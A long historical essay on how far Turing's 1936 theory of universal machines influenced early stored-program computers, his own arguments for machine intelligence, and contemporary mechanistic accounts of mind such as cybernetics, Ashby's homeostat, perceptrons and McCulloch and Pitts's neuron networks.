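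Eckert's memory was a tube of mercury called a delay line. Digits travelled through it as pulses of sound, and a circuit at the far end sent them back to the start, so one tube could store hundreds of digits. Williams's memory at Manchester stored digits as charged spots on the screen of a cathode ray tube.

These memories gave engineers a reason to store programs that had nothing to do with universality. The Z3 was slow enough to read its program from punched tape without much delay. Von Neumann expected the new electronic machines to multiply two ten-digit numbers in a thousandth of a second, so a slow tape would have kept them waiting most of the time. ENIAC's cables could direct operations at electronic speed, but rearranging them for a new problem could take weeks. Storing the instructions in a large electronic memory could avoid both problems.

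Burks remembered the two approaches clashing at a meeting in 1945. Von Neumann said he could build an adder with five tubes, and Eckert said it would take at least ten. The logic of the circuit von Neumann drew on the blackboard was correct, but the engineers explained that one tube did not have enough power to drive the next in the time available. Von Neumann conceded that it took "5 tubes for logic and 5 tubes for electronics".

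Moore School papers from before von Neumann's first visit in 1944 could show whether Eckert and Mauchly already planned to store instructions in delay lines. If they had planned this, the stored program came from engineers who had not used Turing's paper. Haigh and Priestley think the surviving evidence is inconclusive about how to divide the credit for EDVAC. No document could show that a single contribution was the breakthrough, because the Manchester Baby needed both a working memory and a plan for using it.

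### How computer science adopted the paper

In the early 1950s there were no computer science departments, textbooks or journals. People who worked with computers had jobs in mathematics, physics or engineering, where computing counted as a tool for other research. According to Haigh, those who wanted a discipline of their own needed a body of theory that did not already belong to electrical engineers or applied mathematicians. They assembled one from several fields, including logic and the study of formal languages, and Turing machines suited them because the model left out the hardware.

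Daylight traces much of the paper's rise to a few people interested in the theory of programming languages, including Saul Gorn, John Carr and Alan Perlis. Davis's 1958 textbook introduced many programmers to Turing's work, though one reviewer derided the connection Davis drew with real computers. In 1965 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, decided to name its highest award after Turing.

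A few engineers did use the theory in the 1950s. Shannon proved that a universal machine needs only two symbols, and his colleague Edward Moore described one in 1952 with fifteen states and three tapes. They hoped such simplifications might help in designing complex calculators. The Dutch engineer Willem van der Poel cited Turing's universal machine that year while looking for the simplest computer that would still be universal. Daylight and two co-authors concluded that these engineers learned from the theory that a universal machine is possible and needs no more than four or five instructions. Designers could have used this knowledge in 1945, but by 1952 several stored-program computers were already running.

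Modern courses teach Turing machines as the foundation of computing, but that is not evidence that the engineers who built the first computers needed the 1936 paper. Haigh argues that although builders lay a house's foundations first, the founders of a discipline usually add theirs later.

Engineers did lose something by not knowing the theory. In 1955 Aiken said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as a machine for making out department store bills, he would regard this as "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". Turing's theorem explains why both jobs can be done by the same kind of machine. Davis calls Aiken's remark preposterous, while Daylight replies that Aiken did not need Turing's idea to advance computer technology. Daylight is right about the technology, since Aiken had designed the Harvard Mark I. But when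 Womersley, who had read Turing, saw that machine in 1945, he thought of the universal machine.

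## Turing's argument from universal machines to machine intelligence

Turing expected more from a universal machine than fast arithmetic. Copeland and Proudfoot write that he saw himself as building "a brain" when he designed the ACE, while his employers wanted one machine to do all the country's computing.

The 1945 proposal hardly mentions this aim. In a short passage on chess, Turing wrote that it would not be hard to get the ACE to play, but that it would play poorly. Playing well takes intelligence, and he had told his readers to treat the machine as having none. He thought it could probably play very good chess if people accepted the risk of occasional serious mistakes, but he didn't explain how.

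Turing gave a fuller argument in a letter to Ashby of about 1946, which *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) quotes at length. Ashby was interested in machines that try out variations of behaviour and keep or reject them, and Turing advised him to experiment on the ACE instead of building a special machine. The brain might work by growing new connections between its nerve cells. A computer can't do that, but a program could keep a record of the connections and change it whenever a brain would grow a new one. Only the data in the ACE's memory would change, and at worst the ACE would run slightly slower than a machine designed for the purpose. The universal machine of 1936 also uses a written description of another machine in place of that machine's parts.

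In his 1947 lecture, Turing gave a more ordinary example. The ACE would calculate in binary, but people use decimals. Engineers would normally build a special circuit to convert between the two. The ACE would need only extra instructions, which would fill two of its 200 or so delay lines.

He then applied the idea to learning by imagining a computer whose instructions could modify themselves when there was good reason. After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, yet still produce the same results much more efficiently. Turing compared this machine to a pupil who has learnt much from a master and added much more, and felt "obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence". He conceded that altering instructions provides a mechanism for learning but "does not get us very far". He also thought the ACE's memory, about 200,000 binary digits, was probably comparable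 with a minnow's.

### The argument of 1950

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) contains the fullest version of the argument. Gandy, whom Copeland quotes in an introduction to the paper, recalled that Turing meant the paper less as philosophy than as "propaganda" to persuade philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take intelligent computers seriously.

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and replaced it with one about a game. In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and about 30 seconds later receives the answer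 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't point out the error, but he says later that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

He didn't set out his argument in numbered steps, but it amounts to this:

1. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any discrete-state machine.
2. A discrete-state machine can imitate the relevant behaviour of a brain closely enough to do well in the game.
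3. So a digital computer can do well in the game if it has enough storage and speed and the right program. Whether machines can think becomes a question about programs and storage.

Turing supports the first step by arguing that a table describes everything a discrete-state machine does, as it does for the wheel and lamp. Anyone with the table can work out what the machine will do next, and so can a computer. If the computer is fast enough, an interrogator who sees only typed answers can't tell it from the machine.

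This is correct, but the storage needed can be enormous. The table for the wheel has six entries. A machine with a memory of only 300 binary digits has 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90, so a table with one line for each would have more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice a computer can imitate such a machine only if the machine has a much shorter description, such as a circuit diagram. Computers have one because people designed them. Brains may well have one too, since they consist of many cells of similar kinds, but the theorem does not guarantee that anyone will find it.

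### How much storage a mind needs

Turing measured a machine's storage capacity by the base-2 logarithm of its number of states, which is the number of binary digits it can hold. The wheel has three states, so its capacity is about 1.6. The Manchester computer of 1950 had a capacity of about 165,000, so it had about 2^165,000 states, or about 10^50,000.

Turing explained why this number is so large by considering the paper a human calculator might use. If the calculator has 100 sheets, each with 50 lines and room for 30 decimal digits per line, the sheets hold 150,000 digits. They can be filled in 10^150,000 ways, which is about the number of states of three Manchester machines put together.

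Turing's figures from 1948 and 1950 were roughly these:

| Store | Capacity in binary digits |
| --- | --- |
| Wheel and lamp | 1.6 |
| Manchester Baby, July 1948 | 1,100 |
| Manchester computer, 1950 | 165,000 |
| Practicable with the techniques of 1950 | 10^7 |
| Enough for the imitation game | 10^9 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10^9 |
| Human brain | 10^10 to 10^15 |

Turing favored the lower estimates of the brain's storage capacity. He thought that people use only a very small fraction of it for the higher kinds of thinking and most of the rest for storing visual impressions. He therefore estimated that the imitation game would require no more than 10^9 binary digits, at least if the machine's opponent was a blind man. That is about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer. Speed worried him less, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve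 cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

He predicted that in about fifty years computers with this much storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He thought the main obstacle was writing the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at this rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work was discarded.

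None of these estimates follows from the 1936 theory. Turing said he had no very convincing arguments for his view, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

### Whether a computer can imitate a brain

The second step of the argument is much less secure than the first. In 1948 Turing had classified machines as discrete or continuous, and as "active" if their purpose was a physical effect or "controlling" if they only dealt with information. A bulldozer is continuous and active, a telephone is continuous and controlling, and a desk calculator is discrete and controlling. Turing thought the brain was probably continuous and controlling, but very similar to much discrete machinery. The brain's continuity might therefore matter, though its physical strength didn't.

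In 1950 Turing dropped his earlier "probably" and wrote that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine, because a small difference in the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell can make a large difference to the size of the impulse that leaves it. A computer that rounds off the incoming impulse may get the outgoing one completely wrong.

Turing replied with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. Its answers are slightly inaccurate, and a digital computer can't predict exactly what it will give for π. But the computer can choose at random from suitable answers, such as 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5, 15, 55, 19 and 6 per cent. The interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. So to imitate a brain, a computer only has to give an answer that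 the brain might well have given, not the exact one it would have given.

This seems to me a good answer to the claim that a discrete machine could never pass for a continuous one, but it assumes that someone can work out the probabilities. For π this takes a few trials of the analyser. In a conversation, the probability of each remark depends on everything the speakers have already said, and finding those probabilities is most of the problem of writing the program. The condition of predictability in Turing's 1951 BBC talk is closely related.

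The objection that Turing called the argument from informality of behaviour denies that people live by a definite set of rules. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty signal may show both. The driver can add a rule for that, but then something else will go wrong. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation. According to the objection, a person who lived by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine, so people, who have no such set, aren't machines. This doesn't follow, because there might be machines that don't live by such rules either.

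Turing thought that the objection confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. "Stop at red lights" is a rule of conduct, which a person can think about and choose to obey. "If you pinch him he will squeak" is a law of behaviour, which holds whether or not the person has thought about it. If there were no complete laws of a person's behaviour, the person would not be a machine. But failing to find such laws is weak evidence that there are none. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. The computer was following definite rules, but no observer could work them out from its answers. That answers the objection, though it leaves open whether complete laws of human behaviour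 exist.

### Lovelace and Jefferson

Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. The physicist Douglas Hartree commented in 1949 that this did not rule out building equipment that would think for itself or learn, though the machines of the time did not seem able to. Turing agreed and added an argument from universality. If some discrete-state machine can learn or think for itself, then the Analytical Engine, which was universal, could have imitated it with enough storage and speed and a suitable program. The engine may therefore, in a sense, have had the ability that Lovelace denied it.

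The argument shows that if any discrete-state machine can originate something, Babbage's engine could have too, given enough storage and speed. Lovelace's objection therefore cannot hold for the engine but fail for a cleverer modern discrete-state machine with the same storage and speed. The argument does not show that any machine can originate something.

Turing also considered the claim that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated too hurriedly what they would do. He blamed the claim on a habit among philosophers and mathematicians of assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He didn't use his theorem about printing here, though it would have been a stronger example, since no method can tell in every case whether a machine will ever print a 0, even given its whole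 table.

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it has done so. He thought it easy to build a machine that merely signalled feelings.

Turing took this as a denial that the imitation game tests for thinking. He replied that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. Rather than argue about this endlessly, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners already use something like the game in oral exams, to find out whether students understand a subject or have only memorised it. Turing imagined questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine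 answers that it wouldn't scan. It rejects "a winter's day" because nobody wants that comparison. When the examiner mentions Christmas, it explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance if it could keep answering like this.

Turing gave Jefferson a choice between accepting the imitation game and doubting that anyone else has a mind. But people may believe that others have feelings partly because others have the same kind of body and brain, which a computer lacks. Someone who reasons this way can reject the game as a test of feeling without doubting that other people have minds. The universal machine doesn't help Turing here, because universality means that one machine can produce another's outputs, and Jefferson was asking what produced them. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but thought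 nobody had to solve that mystery before answering his question about the game.

### The unorganised machines of 1948

Turing spent the academic year 1947–48 on leave in Cambridge, studying whether a machine could learn from experience, and described the results in a report called *Intelligent Machinery*. Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory, called it a "schoolboy's essay". It remained unpublished until 1968, so it can have had little influence on the first twenty years of research on machine intelligence.

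Most of the report is about what Turing called unorganised machines, which consist of many simple units connected largely at random. Copeland explains one type, the B-type, in which each unit has two inputs and sends out 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Groups of these units can carry out any Boolean operation. Every connection between units passes through a switch with two settings. One setting swaps 0 and 1. The other always sends 1, which in effect cuts the connection, because a unit with one input stuck at 1 responds only to its other input.

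A teacher can change any switch by sending a pulse along an extra fibre. At first the settings are random. The teacher then cuts some connections and restores others until the network does the required job. Turing thought that an infant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, was an unorganised machine that suitable training could organise.

Turing claimed that a B-type machine with enough units and time could do any job. Copeland points out that this is false of the design as Turing described it. A single digit that enters a unit comes out reversed. The switch on the way to the next unit reverses it back, and then that unit reverses it again, so the network can never send out the digit it received. This is easy to fix by putting two switches in a row on each connection, so that the digit can reach the next unit unchanged. Turing also said he had a proof, now lost, that training can turn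 a large enough B-type machine into a universal machine with a given storage capacity.

Another type, the P-type, is a Turing machine without a tape and with most of its machine table missing. When it reaches a gap in the table, it picks an action at random and enters it provisionally. A "pain" signal from the teacher cancels the entry, and a "pleasure" signal makes it permanent.

### The child machine of 1950

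By 1950 Turing had turned this research into a way to avoid programming an adult's abilities by hand, which he estimated would take sixty people fifty years. In the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton's reading, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" considers both hand programming and a simple program that learns everything from scratch, but recommends combining learning with logic, probabilities and background knowledge. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, programmers could imitate it fairly easily and then educate it, which he guessed would take about as much work as educating a human child.

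Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with changes to the program in place of mutations and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change that might fix it.

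The teaching would include punishments, which make the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and rewards, which make it more likely. Turing saw that this could only be part of the method, because a teacher using only rewards and punishments can convey at most one binary digit per signal. At one signal a second, day and night, conveying a billion binary digits would take nearly 32 years. He therefore also wanted to teach the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, which would carry far more information.

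Turing also suggested building in a system of logical inference. The machine might hold as established facts both "Everything that teacher says is true" and "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'". It would then infer "Do your homework now", and its construction would make it start. Many inferences are possible at every stage, and Turing thought that choosing well among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a feeble one. Rules for choosing could come from the teacher or from the machine's own experience.

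Turing taught a few things to one simple child machine, but his methods were so unorthodox that he didn't count the experiment as a real success.

### Whether learning needs the theory

Numerico argues in *The New Machine* that the unorganised machines are only loosely connected to the logic of the 1930s. A Turing machine's table determines everything it will do, and a universal machine is universal from the start, whereas an unorganised machine depends on outside interference and becomes universal, if at all, through training.

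Much of the learning proposal does not depend on the 1936 theory. People train dogs by rewarding successful behaviour, and an engineer who had never heard of a Turing machine could build a device that worked this way. The theory supplied the P-type's starting point, a machine table with gaps, but Turing could have described the same training method in other terms. The theory also gave no reason to think training would succeed. Even if some setting of the switches would make a network do a job, a teacher may never find it.

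Numerico also reads the 1948 report as saying that only a machine with an architecture like the brain's could perform truly intelligent tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Turing's other statements. He had told Ashby to use the ACE to model the brain's changing connections. According to Copeland, Turing meant to simulate a network and its training on a digital computer, leave it running, and look in occasionally like an "inspector of schools". In 1950 he wrote in a footnote that the child machine would be a program in a digital computer. This plan depended on universality, which was his reason for thinking that an ordinary computer could take the place of any learning machine that moves between discrete states.

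Universality also helps with a puzzle Turing raised about learning. A machine's rules determine how it will react whatever happens to it, so it is hard to see how learning could change them. Turing answered that learning changes only less fundamental rules, and he compared this to the United States Constitution, presumably because ordinary laws change under it. The universal machine works the same way, since its table is fixed but the description on its tape can differ from one run to the next. A learning program would also alter that description as it worked, which the 1936 machine does not do.

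### What universality adds

Turing had trouble defining "machine". He wanted to allow every kind of engineering, including machines whose builders couldn't explain how they worked, and to exclude people "born in the usual manner". But he thought biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and that we wouldn't call this building a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers to the imitation game, a restriction that looks arbitrary.

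Universality makes the restriction to digital computers much less arbitrary. If any discrete-state machine could do well in the imitation game, a digital computer with enough storage and speed could too, so leaving out the other discrete-state machines doesn't change the answer. Turing could then ask about one particular computer, with more storage, more speed and a suitable program. Without the theorem, "Can machines think?" would cover an open-ended collection of devices, each needing a separate answer. The theorem doesn't cover continuous machines, which is why the objection about the nervous system needed its own reply.

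The theorem also changes what people can infer from a machine's failures. Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as learn from experience, use words properly or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they had generalised from the thousands of machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for narrow purposes and useless for anything slightly different. He attributed many of these limits to the machines' small storage.

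An engineer in 1935 whose calculating machine couldn't play chess would have learned nothing about what the next design could do. When a universal machine fails at a task, the fault is in its program, storage or speed. If every program for a large and fast enough computer failed at the task, a new kind of discrete-state machine would fail too. Nobody can try every program, so experiments alone will never prove that machines can't do something. The mathematical objection was an attempt to prove it by logic, and its conclusion could apply to all digital computers only because one definition covers them all.

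Turing needed only a fairly simple part of the theory in 1950. Real computers have finitely many states, so it was enough to know that a finite table describes any discrete-state machine and that a computer can follow the table. A programmer at Manchester might have seen this without reading the 1936 paper. Someone who already believed that the brain was a machine could have concluded that a machine can think without any theorem about universality. But that person would have had no reason to expect the thinking machine to be a general-purpose computer, and might, like Ashby, have tried to build a special-purpose one.

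## Accounts of mind and machine that owed little to Turing

Ashby went on to build a special-purpose machine. Several others in the 1940s also explained thought in mechanical terms without using Turing's theory, and some built machines to test their explanations. In *The Mechanical Mind in History*, Husbands, Wheeler and Holland list the Turing machine alongside accounts of the mind as a circuit of wires and valves, a set of chemical interactions, a self-organising device and a team of special-purpose mechanisms. If clear thinking about machine intelligence required the 1936 theory, the people who developed these other accounts should have made mistakes or got stuck where the theory would have helped.

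### Craik's working models

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) started from people's ability to predict. An engineer, for example, can work out whether a bridge will bear a train before anyone builds it. Craik divided prediction into three steps. The engineer translates the bridge into words or numbers, reasons from these to other words or numbers, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge.

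Craik pointed out that some machines do the same, such as Kelvin's tide predictor, the kind of machine that Turing imitated in 1939 for his work on the zeta function. Craik called such a device a model because it has the same "relation-structure" as the tide, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter, though its moving pulleys look nothing like the sea. He suggested that patterns of nervous activity model the world like this. An animal with a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and avoid a danger before meeting it. Similarly, shipbuilders tested a model of the *Queen Mary* in a tank because it was cheaper than experimenting with full-sized liners.

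Craik thought that a process can keep its structure in a different material, and he had an account of what thinking is for. He then asked how the nervous system handles numbers in a way "so much more universal and flexible than any other" mechanism. He answered that it doesn't have to produce physical objects. Someone who counts by piling up bricks soon finds that the pile falls over or the bricks run out. The nervous system only has to produce combinations of active cells, which get in each other's way much less. Craik compared calculating machines in the same way. One that cubes numbers by moving pointers through space will run out of room, but one that uses gear teeth can calculate any power if it has enough dials.

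This explains why a mechanism might have many possible states, but not how it could model many different processes. Forty switches have about a trillion settings, but they can't add two numbers unless something changes their settings according to a rule. Turing's universal machine has such a rule, a fixed table that lets it follow a description of any other Turing machine. Craik wanted a mechanical hypothesis that would show exactly where it failed, but he had no way to ask whether some processes are beyond every mechanism. He died in 1945, before any stored-program computer had run.

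### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow gave "purpose" a meaning that applies to machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

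"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A clock runs in an orderly way but isn't heading for any such condition. A target-seeking torpedo is, and it gets there by negative feedback, using signals from the target to reduce the remaining error.

Feedback can also make errors grow. Suppose a machine is pointing 10 degrees away from a lamp, and at each step it turns back by *k* times its error. Each step then multiplies the error by (1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.5, the errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the machine settles on the lamp. If *k* is 2.5, they are 10, −15, 22.5 and −33.75, so it swings further past the lamp each time. Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed very similar behavior in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the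 brain at the back of the skull. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Physiologists could test this hypothesis, which came from an idea in engineering and owed nothing to Turing's theory.

They also ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it needs. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, so it predicts one path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's. They thought people might differ from other mammals in being able to make predictions of a much higher order.

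In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow deliberately left out the internal structure of whatever they were studying. They could therefore put a torpedo and a cat in the same class, but they couldn't say how to turn a machine with simple behaviour into one with complex behaviour. They expected that a robot built at the time could move faster and more powerfully than an animal, but that its learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary". By 1950 Turing was treating memory as a quantity that engineers could increase, although this owed at least as much to delay lines and cathode ray tubes as to his theorem. Bigelow had not needed the universal machine to define purpose, but he came to value it later, when he worked on von Neumann's computer.

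### The homeostat and the tortoises

Ashby wanted to explain how an animal or machine could find a suitable response that nobody had designed, unlike a torpedo, whose designer decides how it will respond to errors. His homeostat consisted of four similar units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the currents sent to all four. If the connections were suitable, the magnets soon settled after one was pushed, but otherwise they swung to the ends of their range. Whenever a magnet went beyond a set limit, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switching continued until all four magnets settled. If Ashby reversed a connection, the switches would move again until they reached settings that restored the machine's balance.

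In *The Action of the Brain*, Greif (2018) explains that Ashby was modelling Darwinian evolution. The switches supplied random variation, and the limits acted as natural selection. The four switches had 25^4, or 390,625, combined settings, and a blind search could find a good one fairly often. A hundred units would have about 10^140 settings. Ashby concluded that a large brain must consist of parts that can settle more or less separately.

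Turing's letter recommending the ACE dates from November 1946, according to ashby.info, a website about Ashby's work. The ACE then existed only on paper, so building the homeostat was a sensible choice. Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported that Ashby considered the homeostat the closest thing to a synthetic human brain yet designed. He contrasted it with calculating machines, which "merely take orders" and act on them in predetermined ways. But he also told Turing in a letter, summarised in an Archives Hub catalogue entry, that the ACE could probably imitate the homeostat. If so, a calculating machine could do what the homeostat did, given the right orders, and the contrast was between programs rather than kinds of machine. Turing's theory makes this easy to see but doesn't quite prove it, since the homeostat's magnets moved continuously. Ashby himself described it as "an analogue computer",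 as Ilcic notes in *Máquinas que simulan máquinas*, so a digital machine could only have approximated it.

Around the same time, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots in Bristol that he called tortoises. Each had two motors, two vacuum tubes, a light sensor and a switch that closed when its shell hit something. The sensor turned with the steering wheel, so a tortoise scanned its surroundings as it wandered. It moved towards a moderate light and turned away from a very bright one. When its batteries ran low, bright light no longer repelled it, so it went into a brightly lit hutch and recharged. After a collision, it alternately pushed and turned until it got free.

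Asaro's *Working Models and the Synthetic Method* treats the homeostat and the tortoise as models that scientists used to connect neurons with behaviour. An engineer in 1935 could already buy vacuum tubes, motors and light sensors, and so could have built a tortoise and learned that two tubes are enough for a machine to look after itself in a simple way. The engineer would not have learned from this what a machine with different wiring could do.

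### Hebb and Rosenblatt

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a way for brain cells to learn without a teacher. If one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them becomes stronger. Cells that are often active together then form a "cell assembly", which can stay active for a while after the stimulus has gone. Hebb thought these assemblies were the physical basis of ideas, and that a train of thought was one assembly setting off another.

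Hebb built no machine, and he stated his theory mostly in words. In 1956 Nathaniel Rochester and colleagues at IBM simulated it on computers. In their first network, of 69 cells, no assemblies formed. After they added inhibitory connections alongside the excitatory ones and enlarged the network to 512 cells, assemblies did form, though they still didn't behave quite as the theory required. Because they could simulate the theory on a general-purpose computer, Rochester's group found a gap in it without having to build artificial cells.

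The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron learned from a teacher. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold. The teacher adds the inputs to the weights if the perceptron should have fired but didn't, and subtracts them if it fired when it shouldn't have. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the perceptron should fire when at least one is 1. Both weights start at 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Given 1 and 0, it fails to fire, so the weights become 1 and 0. Given 0 and 1, it fails again, and the weights become 1 and 1. It now gives the right answer for all four possible pairs of inputs.

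Rosenblatt and others proved that if any set of weights gives the correct outputs, this procedure will find one after finitely many corrections. Turing had no such guarantee for his own trainable networks. But for some functions, no set of weights gives the correct outputs. One example is the sum digit in Shannon's adder, which is 1 when exactly one of the two input digits is 1. For a single perceptron to compute it, each weight would have to be above the threshold, since either input alone must make it fire. The threshold can't be negative, since the perceptron must not fire when both inputs are 0. The sum of the two weights would then also be above the threshold, so the perceptron would wrongly fire when both inputs are 1.

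Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a detailed theory of such limits in 1969. Proving that a kind of machine can't do something requires no general theory of computation when the machines are specified in advance, as they are here. For the same reason, the proof covers only those machines. A network with a few more units between the inputs and the output can easily compute the sum digit.

Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer before building one with 400 light sensors and motors that adjusted its weights. In 1958 he told a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory that the only earlier machine to improve spontaneously was Ashby's homeostat. Turing's 1948 report on trainable networks, written for the same laboratory, was still unpublished.

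### McCulloch and Pitts

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts used Turing's theory, but not for most of their work. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they assumed that a neuron either fires or doesn't, that all neurons work in step, and that a neuron fires if enough excitatory signals reach it at once and no inhibitory signal does.

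Suppose that a neuron in McCulloch and Pitts's model needs at least two signals at once to fire. If neurons 1 and 2 each have two connections to neuron 3, neuron 3 fires when 1 or 2 has just fired. If they have one connection each, it fires only when both have just fired. If neuron 1 has two connections and neuron 2 has an inhibitory one, it fires when 1 has just fired and 2 has not. McCulloch and Pitts showed how to combine these small networks to match any logical description of a neuron's firing that refers to a fixed stretch of the past and doesn't require the neuron to fire when no other neuron has.

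They applied this to an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin briefly can feel hot, while one that stays longer feels only cold. Their network has a heat receptor and a cold receptor, a neuron for each sensation, and two neurons in between, here called *a* and *b*. The table shows what happens when the cold receptor fires for one step or for two.

| Neuron | Fires if, one step earlier, | Cold for one step | Cold for two steps |
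| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold receptor | (responds to the skin) | step 1 | steps 1 and 2 |
| *a* | the cold receptor fired | step 2 | steps 2 and 3 |
| *b* | *a* fired and the cold receptor did not | step 3 | step 4 |
| Sensation of heat | *b* or the heat receptor fired | step 4 | step 5 |
| Sensation of cold | *a* and the cold receptor both fired | never | step 3 |

In McCulloch and Pitts's network, a brief touch of a cold object produces only a sensation of heat, as in the illusion. A longer touch produces cold first, but then the heat neuron fires at step 5, after the object has gone. This contradicts their own description, in which the longer touch feels only cold. The error matters little, because they offered the network as one possible mechanism among many, but their theory, unlike Craik's and Hebb's, is exact enough for anyone to find the error with pencil and paper.

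"A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" mentions Turing in one paragraph near the end. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a network with a tape, and with the means to read it and act on it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. Without a tape, it can compute only some of them. They called this "easily shown" and gave no proof.

The tape matters because a network without one has limited memory. A network of ten neurons has 1,024 possible patterns of firing. If it reads rows of strokes one stroke at a time, some two rows of different lengths, neither longer than 1,024 strokes, must leave it in the same pattern, so it can't tell them apart afterwards. A larger network has the same trouble with longer rows. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, reports that Kleene later worked out exactly what these networks can do and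 proved them equivalent to machines with finitely many states and no tape. People still often credit McCulloch and Pitts with proving that their networks can compute whatever a Turing machine can, and McCulloch made the same claim in a letter.

McCulloch and Pitts cited three books on logic and no paper by Turing. But McCulloch had read the 1936 paper by the early 1940s and said in 1948 that it had led him in the "right direction". Piccinini's history shows that much of the theory was older or came from elsewhere. In the mid-1920s McCulloch was looking for elementary mental events, which he called "psychons". In 1929 it occurred to him that they might be the all-or-none impulses of neurons, and that logic might describe how these combine. Pitts had studied logic with Rudolf Carnap and had already published a mathematical theory of neuron networks, including ones with closed loops, which had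 long puzzled McCulloch. Without Turing, they could have produced the small networks and the account of the illusion, but they could not have compared every possible network with every possible calculation.

McCulloch and Pitts thought that comparing their networks with Turing machines gave Turing's definition a "psychological justification", because a Turing machine could compute whatever an organism could. Piccinini points out that this assumes their networks have the same limits as real brains. They knew that their neurons were drastic simplifications. Turing's argument is stronger because it assumes nothing about neurons, only that a person following instructions can distinguish finitely many symbols and states of mind. McCulloch and Pitts also gave "primitive recursiveness" as equivalent to Turing's definition, though Ackermann had published a computable function in 1928 that is not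 primitive recursive.

According to Piccinini, nobody before McCulloch and Pitts, including Turing, had used the mathematical notion of computation in a theory of mind and brain. In that sense their paper depended on Turing's 1936 theory more than any other work on the brain at the time, even though they used the theory in only one paragraph.

### Sloman's two older lines

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman thinks people have greatly overrated the importance of Turing's theory to understanding machine intelligence. In *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence*, Sloman (2002) traces computers to two much older kinds of machine. One kind automates physical processes, as Jacquard's loom did, and the other operates on abstract things such as numbers, as Leibniz's calculator did. The two lines eventually converged in the computer. Babbage's engine, a calculator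 controlled by punched cards like the loom's, fits this account well.

Sloman thinks AI needs distinctions drawn from these machines. One is between a machine's need for energy and its need for information. The cards in a loom supply almost none of the force that moves the threads, but they determine the pattern. Another is between ballistic control, which settles the whole movement in advance, and online control, which adjusts it along the way. A frog uses ballistic control to strike at a fly, while a person uses online control to carry a glass of water. Sloman says that software engineers know such ideas intuitively, and that most of these ideas have nothing to do with Turing machines.

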